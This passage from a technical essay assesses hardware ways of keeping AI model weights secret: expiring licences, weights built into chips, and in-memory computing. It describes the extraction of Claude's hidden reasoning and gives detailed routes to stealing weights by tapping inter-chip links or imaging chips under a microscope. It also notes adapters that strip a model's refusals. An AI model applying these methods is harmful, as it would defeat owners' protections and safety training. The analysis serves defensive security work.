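Reasoning is harder to withhold, because the model may need it later in the conversation. Anthropic returned a reference to the hidden reasoning, which the customer's program sent back with the next message. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to write the reasoning out in full. Each step was permitted, as in the composition attacks on HSMs. Anthropic now stops new accounts from editing the conversation before the reasoning. A sealed system could go further and keep the reasoning inside the boundary.

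### Licences that expire

The owner can make the sealed software require a new signed licence every day. If the owner discovers an intrusion, they can stop a model that is already running by refusing to renew its licence. The Future of Life Institute demonstration had an off-switch for the same purpose.

With a daily licence, the intruder in the example could collect at most 864 million tokens after the last renewal. An hourly licence would reduce that to 36 million, but a network fault lasting more than an hour would stop the service for everyone.

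A compromised host might try to make a licence last longer by slowing the clock that the sealed software reads. To avoid relying on that clock, the software can send the owner's server a random number and accept only a signed reply that contains both that number and the time. If the host blocks the reply, the model stops. A licence can also limit the number of tokens, and that limit doesn't depend on the clock.

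A model on a customer's premises with no outside connection can't renew its licence remotely, so someone has to deliver licences by hand. A customer who receives one every three months could keep using the model for up to three months after the owner decides to withdraw it. In that case the token limit in the licence is the owner's main protection.

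## Building the weights into the chip

In every design so far, the weights start as a file that software loads into the hardware. The owner therefore has to protect the file, its key and the loader, and trust whoever approves the loader. A chipmaker can avoid loading by manufacturing the weights as part of the circuit.

### How a circuit can hold a weight

Factories print chips in layers, using patterned plates called masks. In a mask ROM, a kind of read-only memory, the pattern on a mask determines whether each position has an electrical connection, and so whether it holds a 1 or a 0. Many old game cartridges stored their programs this way. Nobody can change the contents after manufacture, but a processor can read them by supplying an address.

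A hardwired model doesn't need addresses for its weights if the same circuit stores each weight and does the arithmetic. Multiplying by a fixed number takes much less circuitry than multiplying by a variable one. To double a binary number, for example, the designer only has to connect each wire one place to the left. The "2" exists only as a pattern of wires, and software has no command that would return it.

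### Taalas's HC1

Taalas, a start-up founded in Toronto in 2023, unveiled a chip of this kind in February 2026. The chip, called HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Taalas says it measures 815 square millimetres, has 53 billion transistors and generates over 17,000 tokens a second for one user. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 30 milliseconds. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic describes the chip as nearly ten times faster than the best alternative, a comparison based partly on Taalas's own tests.

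Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor in the mask ROM stores four bits and does the related multiplication. The company has kept most other details secret. HC1 uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which Bajic admits makes its answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. The second generation will use standard 4-bit numbers.

Some of the chip is rewritable. According to kaitchup, in *Taalas HC1*, its on-chip memory holds the working data for each conversation and any fine-tuned weights. These take the form of low-rank adapters, which change a fixed matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin ones:

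$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

HC1 holds the weights of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so it has not tested whether the chip can keep weights secret. Taalas chose the model partly because it is publicly available, and markets the chip on speed, cost and power use.

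Bajic planned to follow it with a mid-sized reasoning model in spring 2026 and a leading model on second-generation chips in the winter. Taalas appears to have launched neither by early December. In August, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company and combine its technology with AMD's Instinct GPUs. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion in conditional payments.

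### Weights in the metal wiring

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, propose storing the weights in the wires above the transistors. Their example is GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with 4-bit weights. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the chip can group the inputs by weight before multiplying:

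$$\sum_i w_i x_i = \sum_{a} a \left(\sum_{i:\,w_i = a} x_i\right)$$

Here $a$ runs through the 16 possible weight values. Each artificial neuron has 16 regions, one per value, and a wire carries each input to the region for its weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total once, by its weight value. A neuron with 2,880 inputs therefore needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. To change a weight, the designer moves a wire to another region.

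This saves money as well as space. Liu and colleagues estimate that hardwiring the model in the obvious way would take more than 200 different sets of masks and cost $6 billion. Encoding the weights in the wires makes the design about 15 times denser, so it fits on 16 chips. These chips can share 60 of their 70 mask layers because only the upper wiring differs, which cuts the mask cost by another factor of 7.4, or 112 in total. The masks then cost about $65 million, out of $184 million for the whole first version.

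Liu and colleagues designed and simulated the Hardwired-Neurons processor but did not report making one. They laid out the circuits with standard chip-design software, checked that the layout met the manufacturing rules, and used a simulator to estimate how 16 chips would work together.

The hardwired system reportedly produces 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times as many as an Nvidia H100, and 1,047 times as many tokens per unit of energy. But the H100 in this comparison produced only 45 tokens a second, which looks more like the speed of a single conversation than the total output of a busy server. The hardwired system reaches its total by handling up to 216 conversations at once, at about 1,160 tokens a second each, which would still be about 26 times as fast as the H100 for each user.

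The low baseline matters more for cost. Liu and colleagues claim 12.65 times as much throughput per dollar over three years if the model never changes. This advantage would disappear if each H100 produced about 570 tokens a second. A busy H100 could probably produce far more, since Yin and Wang measured thousands of tokens a second on the newer B300 with a model that uses more parameters per token.

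### How many chips a large model needs

The trillion-parameter example model would need far more hardwired chips than ordinary accelerators, which could hold it in six B200s.

| Design | Parameters per chip | Chips for one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 8 billion | 125 |
| Taalas's second generation, as planned | 20 billion | 50 |
| Hardwired-Neurons processor | 7.5 billion | About 133 |

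Bajic told The Next Platform that even models with trillions of parameters would need only a "few tens of chips". This is a little optimistic, since at his own figure of 20 billion parameters per chip, a one-trillion-parameter model would need 50 chips and a two-trillion-parameter model would need 100. No published test covers a hardwired model of this size. Taalas's figures for the smaller DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, also come from a simulation, and kaitchup quotes them.

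Liu and colleagues estimate that the first set of chips for a one-trillion-parameter model would cost $462 million, nearly six times the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. A developer would need a very large number of users, or have to value sealing the weights very highly, to justify that cost for a model it might replace within a year.

### What an intruder can no longer reach

Hardwiring the weights rules out several attacks that TEEs are open to. No key service releases the weights, so a thief can't obtain them by forging an attestation report. The weights don't cross a memory bus, where an interposer could record them, or sit in HBM, where a compromised host could copy them. If the designer has left no other way to read out the weights, an intruder who fully controls the host can only send questions and collect answers, which still allows distillation.

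Hardwiring the weights also protects the owner better against sabotage, since malware can't swap them for altered ones. The chips may be easier to enclose in a tamper-detecting case, because Taalas's design needs no liquid cooling and its server draws 2.5 kilowatts, compared with about 14 for a server with eight B200s.

The chip's test circuits can still expose the weights. A factory has to check every chip, usually through built-in chains that load values into internal registers and shift out the results. If a tester sets one input of a layer to 1 and the rest to 0, the outputs are the weights attached to that input. The maker therefore has to disable these circuits permanently after testing, typically by blowing fuses. A well-equipped laboratory may be able to reconnect them with a focused ion beam, which can cut a chip's wires and add new ones.

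An intruder who can load any adapter onto the chip can train one that removes the model's refusals. The adapter can also change the inputs to the hardwired layers, which may help the intruder work out their weights. The chip should therefore accept only adapters that the owner has signed.

A less obvious problem is that the links between chips can leak the weights. In the design by Liu and colleagues, four chips share each query matrix, one of the matrices a model uses to decide which earlier tokens matter. Each chip multiplies 720 of the inputs by its own part of the matrix and sends the result to its neighbours, which add theirs. Someone who taps the links can record the inputs and results and solve for the weights with the same matrix algebra used in a composition attack. About 720 tokens with sufficiently varied inputs would be enough to recover one chip's part. The answers would be slightly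 inexact, but the thief could round them to the correct weights because a 4-bit weight has so few possible values.

This attack doesn't extend to most of the model. Based on the dimensions Liu and colleagues give, about 98% of the weights are in the experts, the parts of the model that switch on only for some tokens. Each expert runs several steps inside one chip before anything crosses a link. Still, the owner should encrypt the links or put all the chips in one sealed case. The embedding tables also need protection, because this design keeps them in ordinary HBM and has to load them the way weights are normally loaded.

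### What the factory receives

With an ordinary accelerator, the factory never has the weights. With a hardwired chip, it can't do its job without them. HC1's maker needs the model before it can begin, and Taalas has its chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A developer who hardwired a secret model this way would be handing it to several companies:

| Stage | What contains the weights | Who could copy them |
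|---|---|---|
| Design | The original weights and the layout files | The chip designer and its contractors |
| Mask making | The data for each mask, and the masks themselves | The mask maker |
| Manufacturing | Masks, finished chips and rejected chips | The factory |
| Testing and packaging | Working chips with open test circuits | The testing company |

Anyone who has the layout files and knows how the design encodes a weight can extract the whole model with a program. RAND's SL3 rule that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights would be very hard to follow across four companies.

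Someone has to watch each rejected chip being destroyed, because a chip with one broken circuit still contains nearly all its weights. Chips as large as HC1 often have defects, and if half of them fail, the factory produces as many rejects as usable chips. The masks also need guarding for as long as the owner might want more chips. The 16-chip design has about 160 masks to guard, since each chip has about ten layers that carry weights.

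Metal wiring offers a partial solution. Liu and colleagues suggest preparing wafers that contain everything except the upper wiring, then adding the weights. They do this to make updates cheaper, but an owner could also use it to keep the weights secret. A leading factory could make the common wafers without seeing the model, and a smaller, guarded factory could add the last layers, which don't need the most advanced printing machines. The two factories' processes would have to match closely, though.

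### Reading the weights from a finished chip

Hobbyists who preserve old arcade games have recovered programs from mask ROMs by opening the chips and photographing them under a microscope. Modern chips have much finer details, so a thief would need an electron microscope. The thief would remove the packaging, polish away one layer at a time, photograph each layer, and use software to trace the connections.

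As a rough estimate, imaging one chip with the metal-wiring design would take about 19 days. Its upper wires are at least 40 nanometres wide, so an image with 20-nanometre pixels should show them. At that resolution, one layer of an 827-square-millimetre chip takes about 2 trillion pixels, which a microscope recording 10 million pixels a second would capture in 2.4 days. There are eight layers to image, four of wiring and four of the connections between them.

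| Target | One microscope | 20 microscopes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B, 16 chips | 10 months | 15 days |
| Example model, 133 chips | 7 years | 4 months |

These figures leave out the polishing and the time lost to mistakes, but the work still looks affordable for the attacker that SL5 describes. The attacker also needs much less accuracy than someone copying a key, because one wrong bit makes a key useless, while a model would probably work almost as well with one weight in a thousand misread.

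HC1 should be harder to photograph, because Taalas stores its weights at the level of the transistors, where the details are finer. X-rays can show such details without polishing the chip. *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* (Holler et al., 2017) reports an X-ray map of the transistors and wiring in a piece, about 10 micrometres wide, of an Intel processor. Imaging all of HC1 would mean scanning about 8 million such pieces, so X-ray imaging is not yet a practical way to steal a model.

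A tamper-detecting case doesn't solve the problem, because the weights are part of the circuit and can't be erased the way an HSM erases its keys. They also remain when the power is off, so a thief can steal a server, switch it off and take as long as they like to read the weights. The thief may not even need a microscope, since a stolen set of chips that starts without authorisation is a working copy of the model.

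### A model that nobody can correct

Suppose the owner discovers after delivery that someone poisoned the training data so that a certain phrase makes the model write insecure code. The owner could load a corrected version on an ordinary accelerator. On a hardwired chip, they can load an adapter that suppresses the behaviour, but the original weights remain, so anyone who can remove the adapter can bring the flaw back.

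A proper correction needs new chips. Bajic says Taalas can turn an unfamiliar model into hardware in two months. Liu and colleagues estimate that replacing only the weights in their 16-chip system would cost $44.3 million. The owner then has to find and destroy every old chip, including any that belong to customers. An owner might accept this for a small model with a narrow, stable job, such as transcribing speech. It is less practical for leading models, which developers update every few months.

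### Memory that does the arithmetic

In-memory computing also does the arithmetic where the weights are stored, but in memory cells that the owner can rewrite. In the analogue version, each cell conducts electricity more or less easily, and how easily it conducts represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages $V_i$ to the rows of a grid. A cell with conductance $G_{ij}$ passes a current of $G_{ij}V_i$, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire:

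$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij}V_i$$

The column currents are therefore the result of a whole matrix multiplication, done without moving any weights. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight two cells, one for the positive part and one for the negative, and subtract the second current from the first.

As a seal, a chip that stores weights as conductances in memory cells falls between an accelerator and a hardwired chip. The factory receives blank memory, and the owner can correct the model or erase it. But erasing takes time and power, and in many designs the cells keep their contents when the power is off. The chip also needs a circuit that reads individual cells, because setting a conductance precisely usually means sending a pulse, measuring the cell and adjusting it. The owner has to block that circuit once the weights are in place.

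Analogue chips are still small. Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described one with 35 million cells in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023), and used five of them to run a speech model with 45 million weights. At that rate, the example model would need about 110,000 chips. Liu and colleagues also object that analogue designs either still have to load weights or have too much overhead from converting between analogue and digital signals.

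Doing the arithmetic in the memory can also reveal something about the model. If someone applies a voltage $V$ to row $i$ alone, the total current is

$$I = V\sum_j G_{ij}$$

Measuring the power supply therefore gives the sum of a row but not its individual weights. A user who can only choose tokens has far less control over the inputs than this measurement requires. In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2022), Wang and colleagues simulated the power use of such chips and used it to work out the type, order and size of a network's layers. A thief could use these details but would still be far from having the weights.

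Ordinary encryption works poorly here because the chip would have to decrypt the weights before using them, which loses the benefit of leaving them in place. Scrambling is more practical. *Security Enhancement for RRAM Computing System through Obfuscating Crossbar Row Connections* (Zou et al., 2020) keeps secret which row of positive cells is paired with which row of negative cells. A thief who copies all the cells but pairs the rows wrongly gets a network that misclassifies most images.

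The same idea could help with hardwired chips. The owner picks a secret matrix $P$ that shuffles the inputs and reverses the signs of some of them, and gives the factory $WP$ instead of $W$. A small circuit on the chip applies the reverse operation to each input:

$$(WP)(P^{-1}x) = Wx$$

The chip can generate $P$ from a 32-byte key. The owner loads the key after delivery, and the chip erases it when it detects tampering. The factory and anyone who examines the chip under a microscope would then find only scrambled weights.

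This protection is much weaker than a standard cipher, because the numbers remain visible. A thief might match the rows of different layers by their statistics, such as the typical size of their weights. All chips made from the same masks also share a key, so someone who extracts it from one chip can unscramble every copy.
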